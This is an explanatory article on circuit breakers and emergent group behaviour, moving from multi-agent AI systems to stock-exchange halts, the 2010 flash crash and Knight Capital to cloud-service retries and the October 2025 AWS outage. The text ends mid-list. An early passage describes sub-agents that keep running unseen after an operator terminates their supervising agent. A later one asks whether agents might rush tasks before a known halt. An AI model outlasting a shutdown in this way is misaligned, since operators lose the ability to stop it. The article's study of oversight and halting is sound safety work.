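# Circuit breakers and emergent behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

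## What a circuit breaker is, and what makes behaviour emergent

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or slows an activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, together with a rule for starting again. The name comes from electrical engineering, where a breaker cuts the current when it exceeds what the wiring can safely carry. Unlike a fuse, which has to be replaced after it cuts the current once, a breaker can be reset. Thomas Edison described an early form in an 1879 patent application, and the small breaker in a modern household panel resembles one that Brown, Boveri & Cie patented in 1924. Stock exchanges borrowed the term for rules that pause trading after a steep fall in prices, and programmers borrowed it for code that stops calling a failing service and tries again later.

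The term "circuit breaker" has most recently been borrowed for groups of AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists circuit breakers among the controls for such groups, from a limit on how fast one agent may act to a pause of a whole market. Gradient Institute, the Australian research organisation that employs them, prepared the work for the Australian government.

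### Agents and groups of agents

An agent here is a program, today usually built on a language model, that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they affect one another, whether through messages, shared files, a market or some other common resource.

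In an invented example, a clinic uses 100 boxes of disposable gloves a week and leaves the buying to a purchasing agent, which delegates to three sub-agents. One forecasts demand, one compares suppliers' prices, and one places the weekly order, with a cap of 500 boxes per order. Because the clinic has good records of its purchases but not of its glove use, the forecaster takes last week's order as its estimate of demand and adds ten per cent for safety. The ordering sub-agent orders the forecast amount. The next week, the forecaster treats that larger order as demand and adds another ten per cent.

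After *n* weeks the order is 100 × 1.1ⁿ boxes. By week sixteen the clinic is buying 459 boxes a week and has a surplus of about 2,350. The cap first blocks an order in week seventeen. Every agent has followed its instructions. The growth comes from the loop between two of them, and neither would produce it alone.

Arrangements like this were less common in mid-2026 than talk about them might suggest. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but rarely connected them by design. The main exception was coding assistants, which start several agents to work on parts of a programming job. Agents working for different employees could also encounter one another through shared documents, calendars or code.

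A kill switch stops a system when a person orders it to. Unlike a circuit breaker, it implies neither an automatic trigger nor a plan for resuming. Either device can leave part of a system running. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which an operator terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it started keep running unseen. An employee of the clinic might shut down the purchasing agent on Friday and still receive a delivery of gloves on Monday because its sub-agents kept ordering. The term "circuit breaker" has one other use in AI research. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a training method that interrupts harmful processing inside a single model.

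### Three meanings of "emergent"

Emergent behaviour, broadly, is a pattern in a whole group that comes from interaction and that nobody could find by examining any one member. The glove orders fit this definition. But writers on emergence have made the idea more precise in different ways, and anyone designing an alarm has to know which definition is being used.

One meaning of emergence is surprise. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, proposes a test for researchers who build lifelike behaviour in software and robots. A system passes if its designer specifies local interactions in one vocabulary, an observer who knows the design describes the running system in another, and the observer cannot easily see how the first leads to the second. The trouble is that the result can change as observers become familiar with a technique, even if the system stays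 the same. In the paper's example, simulated birds that follow three steering rules (keep clear of neighbours, match their heading, move towards their average position) form flocks that part around obstacles and rejoin. This was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues allow that it may no longer pass, because computer graphics has made the technique familiar.

Emergence can also mean that the whole has a kind of property that no part could have. A cup of water is fluid and transparent, but a single molecule is neither. Bedau calls this nominal emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* and notes that the category is very broad. It includes even a circle, which has a shape although its points have none, and anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can work out that they make a circle. The clinic's order spiral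 is also nominally emergent, and anyone who writes down both rules can use the formula to calculate the size of any future order.

The more demanding meaning is Bedau's own. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts, plus the external conditions, "but only by simulation". To find out what such a system will do, one has to run it, or a copy of it, step by step.

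Bedau's illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Cells on a grid are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether a pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino will grow for ever is to run the game. The pattern changes and throws off debris for 1,103 steps, then settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Conway proved that the game can carry out any computation, so no procedure can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle.

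Philosophers have disputed whether weak emergence is a fact about systems or about what we can know. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, critics such as Wilson (2013) objected that a definition based on what one can derive describes the limits of knowledge rather than the system. Bedau's original paper had claimed that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to simulate the system, though it would do so faster. The designer of a monitor, meaning whatever observes the system and raises the alarm, doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the designer is in the same position on either view. Nor does any alarm depend on strong emergence, the claim that wholes have causal powers their parts cannot account for. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in contemporary science.

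Weak emergence is the most useful sense of emergence for a monitor. Surprise is a poor test because it fades when a failure recurs, while the damage stays the same. Nominal emergence is more useful because it means the pattern appears in no single agent's log, so the designer has to measure something about the group. Weak emergence includes that condition and adds that inspecting the design beforehand won't reveal what the group will do, so someone has to watch it running.

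Bedau notes that although nobody can predict whether a given random pattern in the Game of Life will soon produce a glider (a small shape that travels across the grid), an observer of many runs can still measure how often it happens. A baseline, or record of normal behaviour, works the same way for agents, but it is less reliable. The Game of Life's rule never changes, whereas language models generate text partly at random, and a new version of a model can alter how the whole group behaves.

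### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

If the behaviour of a group does not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of its members, testing the members one at a time will miss some of it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They were referring to agents that all belong to one organisation and work under common oversight, so the problem can arise without a hostile outsider.

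Some of the reasons they give apply to the clinic. Each agent has only some of the information. The ordering sub-agent has a forecast and a cap but can't see what is in the cupboard. Agents also tend to accept one another's output without question, where a human buyer might have asked why a small clinic needed 459 boxes. Later steps then build on early mistakes. The agents treat an inflated order in week three as evidence of demand in week four, and the longer this continues, the harder it is to find the original error.

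Adding agents can also help, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. If several agents vote on an answer, the majority may correct one agent's error. Voting works to the extent that the agents make different errors. Agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, and agents that can see one another's answers tend to reinforce a shared mistake instead of checking it. In either case, an answer that five agents agree on may be little more reliable than one agent's answer.

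Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, reach the same conclusion from reliability engineering: bad outcomes can arise "even when each individual agent behaves as intended". They add that some group behaviour appears only at scale. A trial with ten agents may therefore go well and reveal nothing about how a thousand would behave.

This shows that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe group. How often groups fail depends heavily on their design. Reid and colleagues (2026) saw minimal scope for emergent failure in the tightly restricted customer-service systems they examined, where one agent typically hands a query to the next with the full context, and often only one agent is active at a time. These restrictions make the systems less flexible, because the agents can solve fewer problems on their own.

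### Six questions about any halt

A complete description of a circuit breaker includes what it measures, what threshold trips it, who or what acts, what the halt covers, how fast it acts and how activity resumes. The same questions apply to an exchange, a data centre or a group of agents, and an arrangement that leaves one unanswered is incomplete. Here are the answers for a household breaker and for a rule the clinic might adopt.

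| Question | Household breaker | Clinic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | Current in the wire | Surplus boxes in the cupboard |
| What threshold trips it? | For a common 10-amp type, 30 to 50 amps at once; smaller overloads after a delay | More than 400 boxes, or four weeks' use |
| Who or what acts? | The device itself | A program outside the four agents |
| What does the halt cover? | One circuit in the house | New glove orders only |
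| How fast does it act? | A fraction of a second for a large fault | Before the next weekly order |
| How does activity resume? | A person resets the lever | A person corrects the forecast, then lifts the halt |

The clinic's rule would trip in week eight, with about 460 surplus boxes, nine weeks before the cap on single orders has any effect. A threshold of 100 boxes would trip in week four, but it would also trip whenever somebody stocked up before a public holiday, and staff who get enough false alarms learn to override them. Electrical engineers had the same problem with motors, which draw a brief surge of current when they start. That is why electrical breakers wait before tripping on small overloads.

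Resuming is often harder than it looks. An electrical breaker can interrupt a fault safely and then explode when someone resets it with the fault still there. The clinic would have a similar, less dramatic problem if staff lifted the halt without correcting the forecast. The forecaster would treat a week without orders as a week without demand, add ten per cent to zero, and order nothing. The clinic would then run out of gloves because of the same rule that had given it far too many.

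### Known failures and unanticipated ones

Overstocking is a known failure that any shopkeeper could have anticipated, so a breaker for it only requires choosing a threshold and accepting some false alarms. For an unanticipated failure, nobody has chosen the variable to measure, so no threshold can be set. In household wiring, for example, a loose connection can overheat and start a fire while the current stays within its normal range, and a breaker that measures only current will not trip.

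Suppose forty clinics use price-comparison agents built on the same model. One morning all forty agents pick the same cheapest supplier, which runs out of stock. Each clinic's supplies had looked normal the day before, and so had each order. Tracking the share of all forty clinics' orders going to one firm would have given warning, but no clinic can see that share. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap.

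An observer who sees everything a system does may still lack the right category for its behaviour. The AI researcher Luc Steels described a robot with two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together made it travel along a wall at a steady distance. He considered this emergent because describing it requires a category, "steady distance from the wall", that nothing in the robot sensed or used. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, arguing that anyone who knew the two behaviours could have predicted the result. Steels's criterion is more useful for monitoring, because a log of everything the robot senses would have no column for wall-following unless somebody thought to add one.

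The usual proposal for failures of this kind is to monitor for departures from a baseline instead of for a particular fault. Xing and Lin describe, as an open research problem, monitors that would combine measures such as resource use, quality of coordination and divergence from expected plans, and would interrupt the agents when something looked anomalous. With a baseline, the designer doesn't have to name the failure in advance, but someone still has to decide which quantities to include. In the case of the forty clinics, a monitor that compared stock levels and order sizes with their baseline would have found nothing unusual that week.

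## Stock exchanges: halting trade among interacting algorithms

A stock market, unlike the forty clinics, has a single figure that all participants influence and can see, which is the price. Since 1988, American exchanges have automatically halted trading when prices fall steeply. A presidential task force had recommended such halts after the crash of October 1987, when American shares lost about a fifth of their value in one day, to give people time to talk to one another and find out what was happening. By 2010, much of the trading came from programs that reacted to one another within thousandths of a second, so the halts had to work on interacting algorithms as well.

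### The rules in the United States

American exchanges run two main kinds of automatic halt. One stops trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. The other, limit up-limit down, keeps each share's price within a moving band and pauses trading in that share alone if its price stays at the edge of the band.

| Question | Market-wide halt | Limit up-limit down |
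|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | The S&P 500 against the previous day's close | Offers to buy and sell one share, against its average price over the past five minutes |
| What threshold trips it? | Falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent | 5 per cent either way for large companies, 10 per cent for most others, more for shares at $3 or less |
| Who or what acts? | All the exchanges, under a common rule | The exchange that lists the share |
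| What does the halt cover? | All shares, with the options and index futures tied to them | One share, wherever it trades |
| How fast does it act? | At once | After 15 seconds at the edge of the band |
| How does activity resume? | By auction after at least 15 minutes; after a 20 per cent fall, the next trading day | By auction after a pause of at least five minutes |

The S&P 500 closed at 2,711.02 on Friday 13 March 2020, early in the pandemic. Before the market opened on Monday, People's Pundit Daily's *Futures Indicate Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Could Halt Trading* (2020) listed the day's three thresholds: 2,521.24, 2,358.58 and 2,168.81. The first was 7 per cent below Friday's close, rounded down to the cent. The index fell through it almost as soon as trading began, and trading stopped for fifteen minutes. Each threshold works only once a day, so after the restart the index could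 fall as far as the second without another halt. It closed at 2,386.13, down 12 per cent and about 28 points above the second threshold.

Falls of 7 or 13 per cent after 3.25 p.m. don't halt trading, but a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day whenever it happens, according to the New York Stock Exchange's guide to the rule, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). Fifteen minutes is a minimum because each share has to reopen through an auction, which collects the waiting orders and tries to match them at a single price. On two of the group's exchanges, if no price is found within a set range, the software widens the range and tries again five minutes later. A share therefore can't reopen until buyers and sellers have agreed on a price, whereas the clinic's staff could lift their halt on gloves without correcting the forecast.

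Limit up-limit down adds a stage between normal trading and a halt. A large company's share that has averaged $25 over the past five minutes may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price at which anyone is offering the share drops to $23.75, trading can continue inside the band for 15 seconds. It pauses only if the orders at the edge are still there after that. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 such 15-second spells in 2025 and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine spells. In the other spells, the price came back, or traders filled or withdrew the orders, before a halt was necessary. The band can be fairly tight despite false alarms because reaching it usually disrupts trading for no more than a few seconds.

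The exchanges plan to leave out the automatic pause at night. From 6 December 2026, when overnight trading in shares is due to begin on the exchanges' common data system, the price bands will be at least 20 per cent wide in each direction, and a share that reaches one will be unable to trade beyond it. An exchange may still choose to halt a share, but the share then stays halted until the night session ends. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order approving the plan, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), explains that trading should resume when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present.

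### 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of interacting trading algorithms began in the E-mini, a futures contract traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Traders use it to bet on the S&P 500 or to insure against a fall in it. On 6 May 2010, traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2.32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, the company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

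That instruction works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, which wasn't the case that afternoon. Many of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. These programs soon tried to sell what they had bought, often to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 9 per cent, their trading alone would call for selling another 2,430 contracts, although hardly any new buyers had appeared. The clinic's forecaster was wrong in the same way, because it counted the agents' own orders as demand.

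On May 6, buy orders were disappearing in a part of the market that few people were watching. Berman (2010), who had led the SEC's inquiry, gave the figures in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. Buy orders for the E-mini, counted at all prices, fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2.40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. But the orders closest to the current price, which traders could see, had been steady for most of the day, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as prices fell. A monitor that tracked volume and that gap would have shown a busy, healthy market.

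From 2:41 to the end of 2:44 p.m., the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. At 2:45:28, an exchange safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds. It does this when waiting orders would trigger one another and move the price too far at once. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The contract reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of nearly 4 per cent, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing makes that explanation hard to dismiss. Five seconds is long enough to break a loop in which programs trading in thousandths of a second react to one another's sales.

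Individual shares had no such pause, and many had their worst price swings after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had set their own limits on losses, positions and price movements, and falling prices triggered these limits one after another, causing firms to pause trading. People at the firms told Berman's team that they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and they were reluctant to trade even if the data were right. Each firm's pause was prudent, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent in the next. Some shares traded for a penny and a few for $100,000. Berman compared the result to a stadium in which half the crowd is standing and half sitting, so that nobody gets a proper view.

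The market-wide halt was not triggered that afternoon. Its first threshold was then a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell by about 9 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading so late in the day, because the first threshold stopped applying at 2.30 p.m. By 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most abnormal trades. The regulators responded by introducing pauses for individual shares, which limit up-limit down later replaced, and by adopting the present market-wide thresholds.

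### Who or what caused the crash

CME Group (2010), the Chicago exchange's parent company, disputed the importance regulators gave to the large order. It argued that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the order was running. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm was targeting 9 per cent of volume and would have stayed near that share however much damage it did. It is more useful to compare the order with the number of offers to buy. Berman reported that about half of the order, some 37,000 contracts, went through before 2.45, in a market with fewer than 50,000 offers to buy at any price by mid-afternoon. The comparison is rough, because new offers arrive as old ones are used up, but it suggests the order was large.

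CME Group's stronger argument was that the other half of the order went through while the price was recovering. The selling therefore can't explain every price movement. Berman accepted this but argued that the order affected the price indirectly, by changing how other participants behaved, after a delay of several minutes.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used the regulator's records of E-mini trading and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading immediately, ahead of slower participants who needed the same scarce buyers. Berman's figures for shares are consistent with this. Seventeen high-frequency firms accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the value of shares traded on 6 May, about the same as on the days around it. In the 15 minutes before 2.45 they moved towards selling, roughly in line with the rest of the market.

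In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing thousands of orders that he intended to cancel, to make other traders believe that prices were about to fall. The futures regulator said he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between sellers and buyers in the 2010 flash crash. But he had allegedly been doing this since 2009, and the market had not collapsed on other days.

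These accounts differ mainly in how much blame they assign to each party. A nervous market, one badly designed selling rule and many fast resellers could together produce a fall that none would have produced alone. The five-second pause in E-mini trading was triggered by the price movement, so it didn't require anyone to identify the cause first. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and spent much of that time assembling data. The E-mini records came from a single exchange and took a few weeks to collect, but the share records came from many exchanges, in different formats, and took three months.

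### August 2015: a thousand halts at once

By 2015 each share had its own price band. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) called 24 August that year the first true test of the new rules. Novick and colleagues worked for BlackRock, one of the largest managers of the funds that had the most trouble that day, so they had an interest in how people understood it.

The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that, before the market opened that day, the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 was already down by more than 5 per cent and the E-mini had reached its 5 per cent overnight limit. When trading began at 9.30, safeguards on the New York exchange delayed the opening of many shares while staff looked for a price.

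This was a problem for exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like shares themselves. Normally the price of such a fund stays close to the value of its basket because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can't do this safely if they can't trade the basket or work out its value. According to the SEC's study, as reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the shares that the funds held had not started trading at the opening. Some funds' prices dropped far below the value of their baskets and hit their bands, and the exchanges halted trading 1,278 times. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 funds and similar products, an average of more than three each.

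Each halt followed its own rule correctly. But a halt in one security removed a price that traders needed to value another, making a halt in that security more likely too. The reopenings were also poorly coordinated. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (National Law Review, 2016), which summarises the study, points to the lack of a uniform approach among the exchanges.

Late openings can't explain everything. The price of a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung violently, although every share listed on the Nasdaq exchange had opened on time, and four-fifths of the funds did not halt at all. Still, the day showed that hundreds of local halts can do harm even when the system-wide halt never trips. The S&P 500 was unreliable in the first minutes because it uses the last available price for any share that hasn't yet opened, which was Friday's close, from before the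 fall.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, and the regulator suspended it after four trading days. It was triggered by movements in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A movement of 5 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a movement of 7 per cent stopped it for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5 per cent threshold soon after 1 p.m. and reached 7 per cent within about six minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it hit both thresholds in the first half-hour of the morning session, most of which was taken up by the 15-minute pause.

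The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders hurry to act before a halt and so push prices towards the known threshold. In China, only two percentage points separated the threshold for a short pause from the one for closing the market, whereas the American thresholds are six and seven points apart. Anyone in China who might need cash that day therefore had good reason to sell in the first minutes after trading resumed, before everyone else.

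Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, in "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", showed mathematically that a threshold can have this effect even if nobody panics. In their model, some investors are more optimistic than others. The optimists borrow to buy more shares than they could with their own money. This is safe while the market is open, since they can sell a little whenever prices fall. They can't sell during a halt, so before one starts they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money. The only buyers are the pessimists, who will pay only what they think the shares are worth.

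Suppose optimists own nine-tenths of the wealth in a market and value a share at $100, while pessimists own the rest and value it at $90. In ordinary trading, the price is close to $99. When trading halts, it is $90, because the pessimists have to be willing to hold more shares. Investors expect this, so the price starts to fall and become more volatile before it reaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The effect is strongest when pessimists own very little, because the price then has the furthest to fall. The basic model assumes that the halt lasts until the end of the day. A 15-minute pause gives investors much less reason to sell beforehand.

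Evidence from real markets is less clear. The American market-wide halt was triggered four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls appeared to speed up towards the threshold, as the magnet effect would predict. It also reported the New York Stock Exchange's reply that on three of the four days the market then steadied near the 7 per cent mark for most of the session, which would be surprising if the halt itself had set off a panic. The acceleration is weak evidence of a magnet effect in any case, because days on which a fall slowed and stopped short of 7 per cent triggered no halt and so are missing from the sample.

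More detailed studies provide some evidence against the magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges used records of individual trades and quotes and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Afterwards, on average, returns stabilised and the pressure to sell eased. The federation is the exchanges' own trade body, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also came out broadly in favour of the halts. It found that prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts increased trading and brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen hardest. It also found that the exchanges reopened at noticeably different times.

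The exchanges also wrote the official study, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), at the SEC's request and with industry advisers. It concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm, and it recommended no change to the thresholds. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) then made the rule permanent after nearly nine years as a pilot.

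All these studies of March 2020 rest on the same four halts. Three of them came within minutes of the opening, which left little time for anyone to see the threshold approaching and rush to sell. Thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 per cent with short pauses do not appear to have made that month worse. China's thresholds probably did make things worse, although there were other reasons for its market to fall that week.

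### Knight Capital and the kill switch

A market-wide halt protects traders from one another but does little for a firm whose own program malfunctions. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new software on only seven of its eight order servers. The eighth still held a routine that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated that routine.

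The old routine was designed to send out small orders until they filled a customer's larger one. But a later change to the system had moved the count of shares already traded, so the routine no longer stopped when the larger order was filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. The old routine then started on those as well. Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system, so its engineers tried to repair the program while it was still trading.

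Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, and the positions grew to several billion dollars.

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and reject any that would break preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The rule does not expressly require a kill switch. The futures regulator proposed requiring one for automated traders in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

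The European Union's rules have been more specific since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, at every venue, and must know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. It must also set limits in advance on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages its systems send. After an automated strategy has run a preset number of times, the system must disable it until a named member of staff turns it back on. That last requirement would have suited Knight's problem well, because it works even if nobody notices that something is wrong.

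This kind of kill function cancels only unfilled orders. Knight would have kept whatever it had already bought, and it would have lost about $10 million for every minute before someone triggered the function.

### What carries over to AI agents

Several of these lessons should hold for groups of AI agents. The firms that withdrew from the market in May 2010 were each following a sensible limit of their own, and companies that give their agents separate limits could produce the same result. If one agent's limit stops it while the others keep running, the others may be working from information that nobody is updating, much as the funds were in August 2015. A halt should therefore cover the agents that depend on one another, which may not match the agents on one team. As with the price bands, it may be better to slow a group down first and stop it only if the trouble continues. Operators should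 also check that reaching a limit actually stops the agents, because Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could stop its orders.

The magnet effect may apply less well to AI agents. It occurs only when participants know the threshold and would lose something by being caught in the halt. Agents built on language models could well know the threshold, since it may be in documents they can read. Whether they would hurry to finish a task before a halt depends on their instructions and training, so it can't be inferred from evidence about share traders.

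Exchanges are also easier to halt than most groups of agents. Every E-mini trade happens on one exchange, which can stop all trading by ceasing to match orders. American shares trade in many places, but all of them must follow a common rule. Agents can act through email, code repositories, payment systems and other companies' websites, and no single operator can block all those actions. The agents also often belong to different organisations, none of which can command the others. Designers who propose halts for markets of AI agents are therefore in effect proposing to build the equivalent of an exchange first.

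A stock price combines the decisions of thousands of traders into one number, and a sudden fall in it is worth investigating whatever the cause. Multi-agent AI systems usually have no such number. A group of agents writing software or answering letters, for example, doesn't produce one. Even in a market, monitoring the price helps mainly to catch sudden failures. Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices and stay there would never trip a breaker that responds only to steep price movements.

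Stopping is also easier for an exchange than for a system of AI agents. Orders can wait in a queue for fifteen minutes and still be valid, and the exchange can cancel absurd trades afterwards, as exchanges did in 2010. An agent halted mid-task may have paid a supplier without recording the payment, or deleted the old copy of a file before writing the new one.

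## Cloud services: the AWS outage of October 2025

Cloud services rent out computing power, storage and databases over the internet. They run on thousands of programs that call one another, and engineers routinely put automatic halts between them. This work is harder to pause than share trading, because a program whose call fails usually has to try again. In October 2025, such retries and some safeguards without adequate limits kept disrupting Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for hours after engineers had repaired the original fault.

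### The software circuit breaker

If a program stops responding, the programs that call it can wait a long time, and each waiting call ties up memory and connections that other work needs. A software circuit breaker sits between two programs and stops the calls after too many failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for programmers, describes it as a machine with three states.

A closed breaker, like a household one, lets everything through. It counts failed calls and resets the count at intervals so that occasional errors don't add up. If the failures within a set period exceed a threshold, say 20 in ten seconds, the breaker opens. Every call then fails immediately without reaching the other program, and the caller has to use something else, such as a stored copy of an earlier answer. When a timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through.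 It closes if enough of them succeed in a row, but if any fails, it opens again and the timer restarts.

The half-open state protects a recovering service, which may handle a few calls but fail again under the full load. A breaker that stays open too long refuses calls that would have succeeded, while one that tries again too soon keeps switching between open and half-open. One of Microsoft's programming libraries waits five seconds by default before trying again, and programmers can make the wait longer after each failed trial.

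A circuit breaker can also cover too much. Suppose a company splits a database across ten machines and one of them fails. A single breaker for the whole database will either cut off the nine healthy machines as well or keep letting calls through to the broken one.

### How retries multiply

Many faults last only a moment, so programmers usually have a program retry a failed call. Suppose a phone app calls a web server, the web server calls an ordering service, and the ordering service calls a database, with each caller trying up to three times. If the database keeps failing, the ordering service calls it three times for every request it receives. The web server tries the ordering service three times, which makes nine database calls. The app tries the web server three times, so a single tap on the screen produces 27 calls to the failing database.

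Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, gives 64 calls for a similar case, because each layer there makes four attempts, the first plus three retries. When the database is healthy, the same arrangement makes a single call, so an ordinary test won't reveal the multiplication.

A very small overload can start the process. In Google's example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. Clients retry those 100 a second later, on top of the next 10,100 requests, so 200 fail, then 300. Google's remedies include retrying in only one layer, waiting for a random and increasing time between attempts, and capping each program's retries, for example at 60 a minute.

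AWS's engineers prefer a cap of this sort to a circuit breaker, according to the software company Nextpoint's summary of AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. They object that a breaker switches the system into a second mode that is hard to test.

### Failures that outlast their cause

Retries can sustain a metastable failure, a lasting overload in which a system does almost no useful work. A temporary event triggers the overload, and a sustaining effect keeps it going after the event has ended. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave these failures a common name, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) summarises the definition used here.

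Before the trigger, the system is in a "vulnerable state", in which it can handle its normal load but might not recover from a temporary overload. Operators accept this because the alternative is expensive. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second, and a cache, which stores recent answers, handles nine requests in ten. Together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle, and the cache can't refill while the database is too busy to answer.

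*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple simulation of a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its client gives up on a request after 5 seconds and retries up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to 5.

When the server's queue could hold 150 requests, the server did not recover in the remaining half-hour of the simulation. A full queue takes 15 seconds to work through, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has given up on it and sent another. Each original request can lead to six attempts, so 5 new requests a second can become 30, three times what the server can handle, and the queue stays full. A queue that can hold only 35 requests turns away more of them during the surge, which limits the longest wait to about 3.5 seconds. The client then gets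 its answers in time and stops retrying, and the server recovers.

Removing the trigger doesn't help with the longer queue, because the trigger was already gone when the half-hour began. Operators have to break the loop, usually by cutting the load well below normal or emptying the queues. Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and found just over twenty metastable failures, at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and engineers cut the load directly in more than half. The failures include at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade. Companies publish reports mainly on serious incidents, so the survey can't show how often small metastable failures occur.

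Brooker (2021) welcomed the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering and health care already knew of similar problems.

### An empty address record

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the outage from 11.48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2.20 p.m. the next day. It began in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), Prime's video streaming failed and the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

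The first part to fail was DynamoDB, a database in which many other AWS services keep their own records. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into network addresses. Because DynamoDB runs on a changing set of machines, AWS updates its DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and put the plans into effect. That night, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

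1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
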